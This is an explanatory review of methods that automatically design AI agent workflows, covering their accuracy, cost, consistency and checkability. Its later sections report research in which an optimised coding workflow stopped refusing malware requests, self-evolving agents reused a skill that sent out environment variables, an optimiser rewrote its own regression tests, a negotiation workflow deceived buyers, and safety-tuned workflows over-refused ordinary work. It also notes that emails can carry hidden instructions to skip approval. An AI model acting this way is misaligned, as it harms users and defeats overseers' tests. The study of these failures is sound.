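With the same executor, FlowReasoner performs about as well as AFlow and slightly worse than MaAS. This comparison may be a little unfair to FlowReasoner, which was trained with o1-mini. Its workflows clearly helped o1-mini, although most of the gain was on MBPP.

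### Choosing from a learned distribution

MaAS, by Zhang, Niu and colleagues, assembles each workflow from ready-made operators instead of writing new code. The operators include a single step-by-step answer, a debate between several agents, and a loop of reasoning and tool use. A workflow has up to four layers of operators. At each layer, a small neural network scores every operator for the query, taking into account the operators in earlier layers. MaAS then adds operators from the highest score down until their combined score passes 0.3. If the top two scores are 0.22 and 0.15, the layer gets both. One operator ends the workflow early, so an easy question may need only one layer.

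Training uses a portion of each benchmark and aims for high quality minus weighted cost, as in the formula from Yue and colleagues. For each training query, MaAS samples four workflows, runs them and gives workflow *k* the weight

$$m_k = \frac{p_k}{\sum_i p_i} - \lambda \frac{C_k}{\sum_i C_i}$$

where *p*ₖ is the estimated probability that the workflow gives the right answer and *C*ₖ is its cost in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Training then makes workflows with higher weights more likely. The paper sets λ at 0.01 or less, so cost mostly decides between workflows that are about equally accurate. A language model also reviews the runs and revises the operators' prompts, temperature and structure.

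Those revisions improved accuracy more than the choice of operators did. Without them, accuracy on MATH fell from 51.8 to 48.2 percent. Removing the early exit lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points but raised the cost per query by a fifth.

On five mathematics and programming benchmarks, MaAS averaged 83.6 percent and AFlow 82.3, both with GPT-4o-mini. MaAS also cost much less on MATH, at $3.38 to train and $0.42 to run on the test set, compared with $22.50 and $1.66 for AFlow.

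A better template closes about two-thirds of the gap between AFlow and MaAS on GAIA, the benchmark that seems to provide the best evidence against templates. MaAS scored 20.7 percent there and AFlow 8.0, but GPTSwarm and AgentSquare, two other methods that search for a single system, each scored 16.3.

### Building the workflow during the run

ScoreFlow and MaAS generate the whole workflow before its first step runs. Kong, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Workflow-R1* that this prevents the workflow from adapting to intermediate results. Their 7-billion-parameter model reasons about the problem, calls one operator, gets the result and then decides what to do next. They trained it on 10,000 questions from the Natural Questions and HotpotQA benchmarks. The reward is 1 for an answer that exactly matches the reference and 0 otherwise, with a deduction for faulty formatting.

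The training method treats each turn, a piece of reasoning plus an operator call, as one unit, while other common methods adjust the probability of each token or of the whole conversation. Every turn in a conversation still gets the same credit, so a useless search counts as a success if the conversation ends well.

Across seven question-answering benchmarks, Workflow-R1 gave an exact match on an average of 33.1 percent of questions, compared with 32.1 percent for AFlow and 27.3 percent for MaAS. About three-quarters of the small lead over AFlow came from Natural Questions, which was in the training data. With DeepSeek V3.2 as the executor, Workflow-R1 scored 50.0 percent, AFlow 45.4 and MaAS 37.2. MaAS did worse than asking the same model to reason step by step, which scored 42.8 percent, so its advantage on mathematics and programming did not extend to question answering.

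*HierFlow* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) drops training and searches for a workflow while answering the query. A model first proposes three ways to divide the query into subtasks, each as a directed acyclic graph, and HierFlow keeps the one with the highest score for coverage and structure. It then works through the graph one layer at a time, starting each subtask with a single model call. If the model's assessment of the result seems uncertain and many alternatives remain, HierFlow looks for better code with a small tree search like AFlow's.

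HierFlow runs each piece of code in a sandbox before scoring it, using outputs from earlier steps or, if there are none, made-up inputs of the right form. If at least half of the candidates for a subtask fail, or their scores vary too widely, a model revises the graph. The first revised step and every step after it in the running order must then run again.

With GPT-4o-mini throughout, HierFlow averaged 78.7 percent on five benchmarks, compared with 77.4 for MaAS and 77.0 for AFlow. On MATH, HierFlow scored 53.7, MaAS 51.9 and AFlow 51.4. HierFlow led MaAS by only 0.2 points on GSM8K and 0.3 on MBPP, less than the variation between HierFlow's own runs. Revising the graph helped on MATH, where accuracy fell to 50.6 percent when HierFlow had to keep its first plan.

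HierFlow took 4.13 minutes and cost 2 cents per MATH query. Li, Liu and colleagues compare this only with Flow, an earlier system without training, which took 3.03 minutes and cost 1.4 cents per query to reach 48.2 percent. The MaAS paper reports a cost of 0.086 cents per MATH query, about 23 times less than HierFlow's. Including $3.38 for training, MaAS becomes cheaper after about 180 queries. HierFlow is more attractive for a few unusual queries, or when no training examples exist. AFlow and MaAS lost 3.5 and 2.6 points on HotpotQA when their workflows came from HumanEval. HierFlow avoids this loss because it isn't trained on either benchmark.

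### The same request in different words

In *RobustFlow*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether the same request, worded differently, produces the same workflow. They made five variants of each of 1,255 benchmark problems by paraphrasing it, adding a requirement, or changing words at random. The paraphrases are the clearest test, since an added requirement can justify a different workflow.

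Their similarity measure first matches steps with similar descriptions. It then produces two scores, one for the order of the steps and one for the connections between them. Let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the numbers of steps in the two workflows, and *l* the largest number of matched steps that appear in the same order in both. Let *R*₁ and *R*₂ be the sets of pairs in which a path leads from one step to the other. The two scores are equivalent to

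$$F_{\text{node}} = \frac{2l}{n_1+n_2}, \qquad F_{\text{graph}} = \frac{2\,|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1|+|R_2|}$$

Two workflows can score as very similar even when one breaks the company's most important rule. Suppose a request produces the workflow translate, look up the invoice, draft, approve, send, and a paraphrase of the request produces the same workflow without the required approval. Four steps match in order, so the first score is 8/9, or 0.89. The original has ten connected pairs and the new workflow has six, all of them shared, so the second score is 12/16, or 0.75.

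ScoreFlow's workflows had an average similarity of 0.73 when requests were paraphrased and only 0.81 when the wording was unchanged, even with the temperature at zero. Paraphrasing therefore caused less than a third of the difference between workflows. When Xu and colleagues reran AFlow's full pipeline, it scored 0.49 for paraphrases and 0.60 for unchanged wording. They then trained RobustFlow to produce one preferred workflow for each group of equivalent requests, and it scored 0.88 and 0.97. RobustFlow's task performance was 6.9 points below FlowReasoner's.

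A company that has inspected the workflow for one refund request cannot assume that the next request will go through the same steps, although two different workflows can give equally good answers.

### Checking a workflow that is about to run

Nobody can review a per-query workflow in advance, because it doesn't exist until the request arrives. Reviewing each one after it is generated is rarely practical. If the company receives 10,000 emails a week and a review takes five minutes, the reviews would take about 21 full-time employees. Testing each workflow on held-back examples is also too slow. In Xu and colleagues' measurements, ScoreFlow took 47 seconds to write a workflow and 108 seconds to run it. Running the new workflow on 33 examples, one after another, would add about an hour.

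An automatic check of the graph adds little delay, since a computer can follow every edge of a small graph in well under a second. HierFlow's sandbox runs reveal more but take longer, and the model that grades the results can make mistakes. On MATH, the grading model's decision to accept or reject a candidate agreed with the final outcome 86 percent of the time when the inputs came from earlier steps and 82 percent when they were made up.

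A failed check also adds delay, because the system must generate another workflow. ScoreFlow regenerates workflows during training until they run without errors and within a time limit. Suppose a deployed version also regenerated any workflow that failed a policy check, and one in ten failed. The average delay would be only about 5 seconds, but one customer in a hundred would wait for at least a third attempt. After two failures, the company could switch to a template that it has already reviewed.

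People can still review whatever stays the same between queries, such as the policy and the available operators. This is easier with MaAS, whose operators are fixed after training, than with systems that write new Python. One workflow that Gao and colleagues print adds an error analysis to its prompt after a failed test, so nobody could check the final prompt before the run. The request can also influence the design. An email that says "no approval needed" might lead a model to leave out an approval step that a template would keep.

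For common requests, it may be better to generate a workflow once and keep it. *Engineering Robustness into Personal Agents with the AI Workflow Store* (2026) proposes reusing workflows across many requests, which spreads out the work of generating and vetting them. This makes a slow check or a human review practical, though each stored workflow covers a limited range of requests.

Systems that change the workflow during a run need a check after every change. In *DyFlow* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), one model plans a small graph for the next stage, another executes it, and the first plans again from a summary of the results. The graphs themselves contain no branches or loops. If the work needs a second attempt, the planning model creates another graph.

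To check each new graph, a checker also needs information from the earlier stages. Suppose the `approve`, `polish` and `send` steps from the earlier example fall into three separate stages. A checker that uses only the third graph would reject every email, including those that nobody changed after approval, while one that records only that an approval took place would let altered text through. The checker has to record which text the person approved and compare it with the text about to be sent. That comparison takes almost no time, but it needs data that exists only after the earlier stages have run.

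## OneFlow: testing whether a searched workflow beats one agent

Each model call in an AFlow workflow receives only its own prompt and the inputs that the code passes to it, even though the same model usually answers every call. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (January 2026), a paper from Amazon and four universities, tests whether this separation helps. The researchers used AFlow to find workflows, ran each one as separate calls, and then ran it again inside a single conversation with one model.

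AFlow's code still chooses the next step, runs the tools and ends the loops, so the single agent in this experiment does not plan its own work. It differs from a workflow of separate calls in how much context the model has. Suppose a workflow needs three programs that solve the same problem. With separate calls, the model writes each program from the problem alone. In a single conversation, it has the first program in its context when it writes the second, and the first two when it writes the third.

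### The proposition and the program

The researchers argue that the two versions are equivalent when every step uses the same model. Let *H* be the transcript of a run, with every message and tool result in order. Their proposition is

$$H^{\text{single}} \overset{d}{=} H^{\text{multi}}$$

which means that every possible transcript is equally likely in both versions. It has three conditions:

- A tool's effects depend only on its inputs.
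- The choice of the next step depends only on the visible history and the tools' outputs.
- The model's output is deterministic, or both versions use the same random numbers.

The proof goes step by step. Both versions give the same model the same task and instruction, so they get the same first message. The second step then has the same history in both versions, so its message is also the same, and so on to the last step.

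The email workflow breaks the first condition, because a reviewer might approve a draft on Monday and refuse the same draft on Friday. The argument would still hold if the reviewer behaved the same way in both versions. A bigger problem is that the proof assumes each step receives the same context in both versions. The implementation adds each step's instruction to the end of the chat as a user message, after all the earlier instructions and replies, while AFlow's separate calls receive much less context. The proposition therefore applies to a different program from the one the researchers ran.

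The extra history may help a model repair a program by showing it earlier attempts. But when the model is asked for a fresh answer, it may repeat its last one, mistakes included, and voting helps little when the answers are copies. Separate calls can have the same problem at a temperature of zero, since the same prompt usually produces the same answer.

### Why one conversation is cheaper

When a language model reads text, it computes a set of numbers for each token that it uses to process later tokens. Serving software can store these numbers in a key-value cache. If the next request begins with exactly the same text, the software reuses them and processes only what is new.

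Suppose three steps each need a 2,000-token document and everything written so far. Each instruction has 100 tokens and each reply has 200. Without a cache, the model processes 2,100 input tokens, then 2,400, then 2,700, for a total of 7,200. With a cache, it processes the document and each instruction only once, for a total of 2,300.

The cached numbers for a token depend on all the tokens before it. The program in the proof changes the system message at every step, and because that message normally comes at the start of the prompt, each change would invalidate the cached numbers for everything after it. Adding instructions at the end keeps the cache valid but also gives the model the extra history, so the proof's guarantee does not cover the program that gets the full saving.

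The researchers could not control the cache for GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, so they simulated its effect on cost by counting every prompt in the finished conversation once as input and every reply once as output. This treats cached text as free, although providers usually charge a reduced price for it. The table gives scores in percent, with the cost of running each benchmark in brackets. OneFlow is the researchers' own search method.

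| Benchmark | AFlow, separate calls | AFlow, one conversation | OneFlow, separate calls | OneFlow, one conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 90.1 ($0.20) | 91.1 ($0.20) | 91.6 ($0.03) | 92.1 ($0.02) |
| MBPP | 78.8 ($0.39) | 78.8 ($0.28) | 81.1 ($0.07) | 81.4 ($0.06) |
| GSM8K | 93.6 ($1.13) | 92.9 ($0.70) | 93.0 ($0.62) | 93.3 ($0.39) |
| MATH | 55.6 ($2.34) | 53.8 ($2.04) | 53.4 ($0.82) | 54.1 ($0.68) |
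| HotpotQA | 72.1 ($1.44) | 68.4 ($0.53) | 73.5 ($0.28) | 73.5 ($0.28) |
| DROP | 83.1 ($0.77) | 81.1 ($0.35) | 81.1 ($0.32) | 81.7 ($0.28) |
| Average score (total cost) | 78.9 ($6.28) | 77.7 ($4.09) | 79.0 ($2.14) | 79.4 ($1.71) |

The researchers conclude that one agent can match or slightly exceed the separate calls. For AFlow's workflows, this is true only of the programming benchmarks. The gain on HumanEval is little more than one problem, and the MBPP score did not change. The other four scores fell, most of all on HotpotQA, from 72.1 to 68.4. Repeated runs on HotpotQA varied by only 0.1 or 0.2 points, so variation between runs doesn't explain the drop. Later answers may have copied earlier ones, but the researchers did not test this.

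OneFlow's workflows performed no worse when run in a single conversation, perhaps because they contain fewer steps. On HotpotQA, both versions have the same score and cost, as they would if the workflow made only one call.

### A designer and a critic

OneFlow keeps AFlow's tree search but scores each workflow on accuracy minus weighted cost and uses two optimiser models in each round. The first, the designer, works much like AFlow's optimiser, but its failure log also includes the reasoning at each step. The researchers found that the designer alone produced accurate but expensive workflows.

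The second model, the critic, reads the designer's code along with the scores and costs of the best workflows so far. Its prompt includes a warning against using more than about five calls per problem without good reason. The critic then returns its own version, and the search tests that version instead of the designer's. This check before execution consists only of another language model reading the code.

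Counting cost during the search saved about twice as much as merging the calls into one conversation. AFlow's workflows cost $6.28 across the six benchmarks when run as separate calls. Merging the calls cut that to $4.09, while OneFlow's workflows cost $2.14 even as separate calls. OneFlow's cost advantage was less consistent with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the executor. Its workflows then cost more than AFlow's on HumanEval and MATH, although they scored slightly higher on all six benchmarks.

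The researchers also measured speed directly on HumanEval, using the open model Qwen-3 8B with a real cache. Running AFlow's workflow in one conversation instead of as separate calls reduced the time per problem from 55.0 to 53.5 seconds and raised accuracy from 86.8 to 90.5 percent. The same change slowed OneFlow's workflow from 4.3 to 4.8 seconds per problem and reduced the number of problems processed per second by almost a third. The cache roughly made up for the longer conversation history but did not produce the large savings seen in the simulated costs.

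### Where structure pays

A fair test of workflow structure gives the workflow and the single agent the same tools, scoring rules and token accounting. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) provides a framework for this. The test also needs tasks that one agent can't already do well. *Pay for the Fault, Not the Flow* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) compared one agent with a model-written workflow, both using GPT-5-mini, on 150 samples from SlideVQA, a set of questions about slide decks. On the original questions, the single agent was 12 points more accurate, and the workflow cost about eight times as much.

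Guo and colleagues then combined the questions into harder tasks in a benchmark called BRAID, which can put five questions into one task along with nine documents. The answer to each question is in a different document, the other four documents are distractors, and the file names don't indicate what the documents contain. On these tasks the single agent's accuracy fell sharply, and the workflow did better even though the agent had the same compute budget.

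The five questions are independent, so the task is easy to divide. A short loop that gave one agent each question in turn would also divide it, but the main comparison's six systems don't include such a loop. The result still matters in practice, since a customer can easily send five questions and nine attachments in one email.

Dividing the work badly was worse than not dividing it. With Qwen3.5-9B as the model, a single agent scored 17.4 percent on BRAID and a workflow from a simple greedy search scored 15.5. A third method, Coalesce, scored 22.2. It splits the task into its smallest parts and estimates the probability *p* that each available agent can do each part, by comparing the agent's description with what the part requires. It then merges parts wherever that lowers

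$$\text{Cost}(W) = -\sum_i \log p_i + \beta L + \gamma N$$

where *L* is the running time of the longest chain of dependent steps, *N* is the number of new agents the workflow needs, and β and γ are weights. The first term treats failures as independent, so five steps with a 90 percent chance of success each have a 59 percent chance of all succeeding.

Correcting faulty steps during the run and keeping a record of each agent's successes raised the score to 25.1 percent. About three-fifths of the total gain over one agent therefore came from decisions made before the run. The full method also raised the score of the strongest model in the study, GPT-5.6-luna, from 42.0 to 49.4 percent. But on physics problems, that model scored 18.8 percent in one call without tools and 17.3 percent with the full workflow.

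### Comparing 28,568 workflows

AFlow normally returns its best workflow and discards the rest, but Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) kept them all in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows*. They replaced AFlow's operators with six patterns of collaboration and ran it on 26 kinds of logic puzzle, with no tools. With GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano as the executor models, this produced 28,568 working workflows. The table compares workflows with and without each operator. Costs are for a set of 20 puzzles.

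| Operator | How it works | Solved, with / without | Cost, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One agent works through a list of prompts | 14% / 19% | $0.14 / $0.15 |
| Star | Isolated workers answer, then a model combines the answers | 16% / 17% | $0.13 / $0.16 |
| Star with coordinator | A coordinator directs the workers in each round | 16% / 17% | $0.24 / $0.14 |
| Debate | Workers read each other's answers and revise | 18% / 17% | $0.13 / $0.15 |
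| Debate with moderator | A moderator comments after each round | 19% / 16% | $0.19 / $0.14 |
| Shared memory | Workers take turns adding to one document | 23% / 15% | $0.25 / $0.12 |

Cadet and colleagues checked the main patterns on searches they had held back. Shared memory was associated with a median gain of 13.5 points across ten kinds of puzzle. Workflows that began with the star pattern scored a median of 4.5 points lower across twelve kinds. Longer prompts were associated with a gain of 11.8 points, about as much as the choice of operator.

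These results partly support OneFlow's approach. A shared document works much like a single conversation, because each worker reads what the earlier ones wrote. A single conversation can't reproduce the isolated workers in the star pattern, but losing them doesn't seem to hurt results much on these puzzles.

However, the comparison is observational. Workflows with shared memory cost twice as much, so some of their advantage may come from more computation. The optimiser model also edits its better workflows over 20 rounds, so later workflows may have longer prompts and higher scores without the longer prompts causing the higher scores. Cadet and colleagues hid the round number from the analysis, but that doesn't remove the link.

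On average across the 26 kinds of puzzle, GPT-5.4 solved about 24 percent in one call, while the two smaller models solved 15 and 7 percent. The average workflow, which could make up to 20 calls to the smaller models, solved 17 percent. Using a better model therefore helped more than using a typical workflow, but the benefit of workflows varied greatly between puzzles. On a puzzle about navigating from written directions, no model solved more than 15 percent in one call, while the average workflow solved 56 percent.

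### Workflows that call real tools

In *FLOWSCOUT*, Hao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested structured workflows on requests that need outside services, such as finding a distance and then a hotel. FlowScout extracts the usual pattern of tool calls from records of completed tasks, adds model steps for planning and writing the answer, and improves the resulting graph with a tree search. The comparison included a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and calling tools, choosing each action as it goes. All three systems used GPT-4o-mini as the executor.

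| System | Answer quality (0 to 1) | Correct tool calls (0 to 1) | Seconds per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct agent | 0.63 | 0.39 | 11.4 |
| AFlow | 0.62 | none made | 18.4 |
| FlowScout | 0.74 | 0.75 | 22.8 |

A language model graded the answers against references. The tool-call measure compares each sequence of calls with one reference sequence, so it can penalise a different sequence that also works. FlowScout's answers also had 62 percent less relative variation in quality than ReAct's when the same queries ran ten times.

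AFlow took longer than the ReAct agent and did no better, which suggests that a workflow without access to the tools adds little on such tasks. FlowScout's lead may come partly from its data as well as its structure. It learned from hundreds of solved finance queries, for example, while the ReAct agent had no such records. A ReAct agent with prompts tuned on the same records, or one allowed twice as much time, would be a closer comparison.

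### The case for keeping workflows

The January study also contains evidence for automatic design. The best manual method, a prompt to reason step by step, averaged 75.3 percent across the six benchmarks. AFlow's workflows averaged 78.9 percent when run as separate calls and 77.7 percent in one conversation, so the search found useful steps either way. But some of the manual results look unreliable. Voting among five answers scored 37.7 percent on MATH, almost 14 points below one direct call. MultiPersona, in which one model plays several characters, has the same scores as the step-by-step prompt on five of the six benchmarks, which may be a copying error.

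A single model also can't replace a workflow that uses several different models, because the models differ in ability and can't share a cache. The researchers tested such workflows with an AFlow search that could use both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The resulting workflows beat all the single-model workflows by 0.4 points on HotpotQA and 0.1 on MATH, but did no better on the other four benchmarks. This was a small trial with two cheap models. The researchers expect better results from a careful design that gives simple tasks to a small model and hard ones to a stronger model.

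The last argument for explicit workflows is that people and programs can inspect them. Hao and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses every action during the run is less stable and harder to examine. But how much a graph shows depends on its nodes. FlowScout's graph shows where a tool will be called, while the model chooses the tool and its inputs during the run. If one of the available tools sends email, a checker has to assume that any tool node might use it.

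Running a workflow in one conversation leaves its control flow in the code, so a checker can still verify that every path to `send` goes through `approve`. The data flow is harder to check. Suppose the company adds a step that should judge a draft's tone from the draft alone. A separate call would give the model only the draft, but in a single conversation the model also sees the customer's email and any instructions hidden in that email, even if the workflow's `reads` line lists only the draft.

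## How optimising a workflow for coding weakened its refusals

The comparisons so far measure accuracy and cost, but a workflow can improve on both while becoming less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) used AFlow to improve a coding workflow and then tested how the resulting workflow handled requests for harmful code.

The search ran for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, starting from a workflow with a single answering step. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model from 2024, performed the steps. The researchers kept the version with the best HumanEval score, then tested it and the starting workflow on the 160 requests in RedCode-Gen, a benchmark covering eight kinds of malware. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

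| Workflow | HumanEval validation score | Requests refused | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answering step | 81.6% | 58 (36.3%) | 87 (54.4%) |
| After the search | 93.3% | 9 (5.6%) | 133 (83.1%) |
| After the search, with a safety instruction | not reported | 21 (13.1%) | 124 (77.5%) |

The model's weights stayed the same, so the weaker refusals must come from how the workflow uses the model. The final workflow looks innocuous. It generates three answers independently, and an Ensemble step has the model pick one. AFlow's own searches found the same pattern for MBPP and HotpotQA, so another search could easily find it.

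Shao and colleagues attribute the result to the Ensemble step, which can favour a more detailed answer even when it is more dangerous. In their example, the request is for a program that takes commands from a remote server and sends spam. All three drafts send spam, but two only print a message about contacting the server, while the third connects to it and reads its commands. The Ensemble step selected the third because it followed the description most closely. The example shows how the step can make an output more harmful, but it doesn't explain the missing refusals, because none of the three drafts was a refusal.

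### Three chances to comply

Suppose each attempt refuses with probability 0.363, independently of the other two, and the Ensemble step prefers any program to a refusal. The workflow then refuses only if all three attempts do:

$$0.363^3 \approx 0.048$$

The result, 4.8 percent, is close to the measured 5.6 percent. But this is only an illustration of how combining answers can remove refusals. With the same three drafts, other rules would give very different results:

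| Rule for combining three drafts | Workflow refuses |
|---|---|
| Prefer any program to a refusal | 4.8% |
| Follow the majority | 30.0% |
| Pick a draft at random | 36.3% |
| Refuse if any draft refuses | 74.2% |

Under the last rule, if each attempt wrongly refuses 1 percent of harmless requests, the workflow would refuse about 3 percent of them.

The attempts were probably not independent. The researchers used a temperature of 0.1, so repeated attempts with the same prompt would usually be similar. Some requests are also easier to recognise as harmful than others. If the model always refuses 30 percent of requests and refuses the rest 9 percent of the time, its average refusal rate is still 36.3 percent, but it refuses on all three attempts about 30 percent of the time.

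The attempted fix also casts doubt on the simple calculation. The researchers told the Ensemble step to avoid unsafe or harmful solutions. If the attempts were independent, about 69 percent of requests would produce both refusals and programs, so following the instruction could have raised the refusal rate to 74 percent. It rose to only 13.1 percent. Either the step often failed to follow the instruction, or the drafts contained few refusals to choose from.

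AFlow also rewrites the prompts, which could explain why a workflow refuses too rarely. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reports that models refused less often on four benchmarks when they worked as agents with access to external information. It suggests that instructions such as "search the web" direct the model towards finishing the task. Adding safety prompts usually recovered only part of the loss.

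Someone could settle the question by counting the refusals among the 480 saved drafts and checking how often the Ensemble step passed one over. Rerunning the workflow with a random choice in place of the Ensemble step would also separate the effect of the prompts from that of the selection.

### How far the result extends

The fall from 58 refusals to 9 is too large to be explained by which requests happened to be in the benchmark. But it comes from one model, one search and one safety benchmark, and the model already complied with more than half of the requests before the search. Nobody seems to have published a replication.

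Other results suggest that combining answers does not always reduce safety. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) measured several hand-designed workflows on 250 prompts from a safety benchmark. Answers were safe 29.2 percent of the time with a single step-by-step answer, 22.8 percent with voting among several answers, and 36.4 percent with a debate between agents. Each figure has a margin of error of five or six points, so voting may have made no difference.

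There is broader evidence that an agent can become less safe without any change to its model. In a separate test, Shao and colleagues gave the same Qwen model a memory of past coding work, and its refusal rate on RedCode-Gen fell from 46.3 to 11.9 percent. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) reports a decline in safety even when the past experience was harmless. Adding examples of refusals helped, but the agents then refused too often.

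*Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026) describes an agent that reused an unsafe method in a later task. The agent first installed a monitoring service that sent out data about a company's computers, and saved the method as a reusable skill. When a later user asked for an ordinary software build script with usage reporting, the agent retrieved the skill and added a command that transmitted the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords.

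### What the graph and the score leave out

The optimised workflow would pass a check for well-formedness, because every edge leads to an existing step and every step gets its inputs. The refusals in the starting workflow came from the model, so there was no refusal step for the search to delete. A company could require a safety review on every path, and a graph check could confirm that the review is there, but it couldn't measure how much malware the review catches.

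The validation score could not protect the refusals either, and optimising for it may even weaken them. HumanEval contains only ordinary programming problems, so a workflow that refuses every request for malware gets the same score as one that refuses none. A refusal is always a wrong answer on HumanEval, so an Ensemble step never loses points by always choosing a program over a refusal.

One solution is to score safety during the search. Rosser and Foerster did this by keeping workflows with the best combinations of capability and safety. Across three searches, safety scores rose by an average of 79.4 percent, and capability stayed about the same or improved. But some workflows got high safety scores by refusing anything outside their usual task, which the researchers found only by also testing helpfulness. One scored 95.2 percent on safety but only 49.6 percent on helpfulness, where the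 starting workflows scored about 86.

In *Harmony Harness*, Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026) studied the related risk of security holes in code that an agent writes for legitimate users. They evolved the agent's prompts, tools and control code on two benchmarks. When they scored only whether the code worked, security rose by 3.3 and 3.6 points on the tasks used in the search but fell by 3.4 and 7.1 points on unfamiliar tasks. Each set had about 30 tasks, so each of these changes represents only one or two tasks. When they added security as a separate objective, it rose by 36.6 and 21.4 points on the search tasks and by 20.0 and 10.7 points on the unfamiliar ones. Only about half the gain carried over, so even a property that the search optimises needs testing on new cases.

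Developers can also retrain the model along with its surrounding instructions. *SafeEvolve* (2026) reports that rewarding both safety and usefulness raised a small Qwen model's refusal rate on harmful agent tasks from 29.0 to 83.8 percent. A company that rents its model from someone else can't use this option.

### Teams that divide the work

The AFlow workflow makes three attempts at the same job. Dividing a job among agents can weaken safety in another way, because each agent may consider only its own part. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight coders, all using the same Claude model.

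One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both on the test data, so the result shows which goal the agents favoured. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and about 1 point with Sonnet 4.6.

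Another model read the transcripts to find out why. Teams were less likely to test the complete program on real data, to notice harm to patients, or to try to fix harm they had noticed. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84 percent of the gap, though the analysis can't prove that they caused it. The link was weaker on a second task, a news recommender, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

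Neither having agents review one another's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification for the whole system and to give one coder the authority to fix any file that threatened the system's safety. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, in teams that people had designed. A generated workflow that splits a task into parts could have the same weakness if no step tests the combined result.

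### Testing each candidate before adoption

The safety instruction in the Ensemble step patched a problem that people had already found. Shao and colleagues point out that it is hard to predict which steps a search will produce, so it is hard to add the right instruction beforehand. Testing the whole workflow avoids this difficulty because it works for any structure. Their deployment checklist includes testing the safety of every modified component before it goes live and keeping a known safe version to return to.

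Even a small test would probably have exposed the AFlow problem. Given 20 typical RedCode-Gen requests, the starting workflow would refuse about seven and the optimised one about one. In *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) recommend comparing old and new versions this way, on the same held-out tasks and under the same conditions.

*Self-Evolving Agentic Workflows via Semantic Decomposition of Complex Tasks* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly tests changes to its workflows. The workflows play bargaining, negotiation and persuasion games in a competition, where the system ranked first. GPT-5.5 uses records of past games to edit a workflow's code. The system then tests the edited version by replaying old situations, using held-out records, or running a limited live trial. If the edited version fails, the system keeps the old one.

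When the model finds a mistake, it can save the situation and the correct decision as a regression test, which checks that later edits don't bring the mistake back. One test checks that the workflow doesn't resend a message that an opponent has already rejected. The main version grew from 165 to 595 tests, and 493 of the 527 edits to strategy code also changed tests. The system also withdrew some changes after adopting them. It added one rule for ending a stalled negotiation at revision 552, removed it at 564 and restored it with an extra safeguard at 579.

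These figures show that the model kept writing tests, but not that it ran them every time. Fu and colleagues note that a message describing a validation step doesn't prove that it happened. The model can also change the tests. In one revision, it changed the expected decision in two existing tests from rejecting an offer to accepting it. That may have been a sensible correction, but an optimiser that can edit tests could also rewrite a safety test that its new workflow fails. A company should therefore keep its safety tests where the optimiser model can't edit them.

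Regression tests also protect only the behaviour that someone chose to test. The competition rewards a player's own payoff, and at revision 612 the persuasion workflow began winning a buyer's trust and then selling them a low-quality product. This is a good strategy under the competition's rules, but a shop would want a test that forbids it.

### What a clean test result shows

Suppose a workflow fails with probability *p* on each run. The chance that *n* independent runs produce no failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5 percent, a clean result is good evidence that the true failure rate is lower than *p*. The upper limit, with 95 percent confidence, is therefore the solution of

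$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. If a test finds no failures, the limit on the failure rate is about 1.9 percent with 160 requests and 0.1 percent with 3,000. A limit of 0.1 percent could still mean ten failures a week for the company with 10,000 emails. If the test finds one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

The runs must be a random sample of the requests that the workflow will face. Running 20 requests 15 times each gives 300 runs but provides little information about other requests. The 595 regression tests aren't a random sample either, because many of them record mistakes that the model had just corrected. The limit also doesn't apply to an attacker who keeps rewording a request until one version works.

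Testing many candidates weakens the guarantee. If 20 candidates each have a true failure rate of 1 percent and each is tested on 300 new requests, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one will show no failures. To keep 95 percent confidence across all 20, the upper limit on the failure rate must rise from 3/*n* to about 6/*n*, so each candidate needs 600 requests instead of 300 to establish the same 1 percent limit. Running the large test only on the winning workflow takes fewer requests, and AFlow does this when measuring accuracy. If the winner fails and the company fixes it, the next version needs a new set of requests.

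The company can apply the limit to per-query workflows by sampling 300 requests, generating a workflow for each and running them all in a sandbox. If none fails, the upper limit on the generator's average failure rate would be about 1 percent.

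## MermaidFlow: rejecting invalid workflows during the search

Testing covers only the inputs tried. Ideally, a program would read a workflow's code and decide whether any input could make it send an email without approval. For workflows in unrestricted Python, no program can answer that question correctly every time.

The reason is Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. It concerns questions about what a program does, as opposed to what its text looks like. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has the property. This short workflow shows why:

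```python
def handle(email):
    any_program()
    send(email, "Thank you for your message.")
```

Suppose `any_program` never sends email itself. Then `handle` sends an unapproved email if `any_program` finishes, and nothing if `any_program` runs forever. A checker that always judged `handle` correctly could therefore tell whether any given program eventually stops, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that. Generated workflows do get stuck in practice. *SEW* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) gives no score for AFlow on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, because the executor got stuck in scripts with infinite loops.

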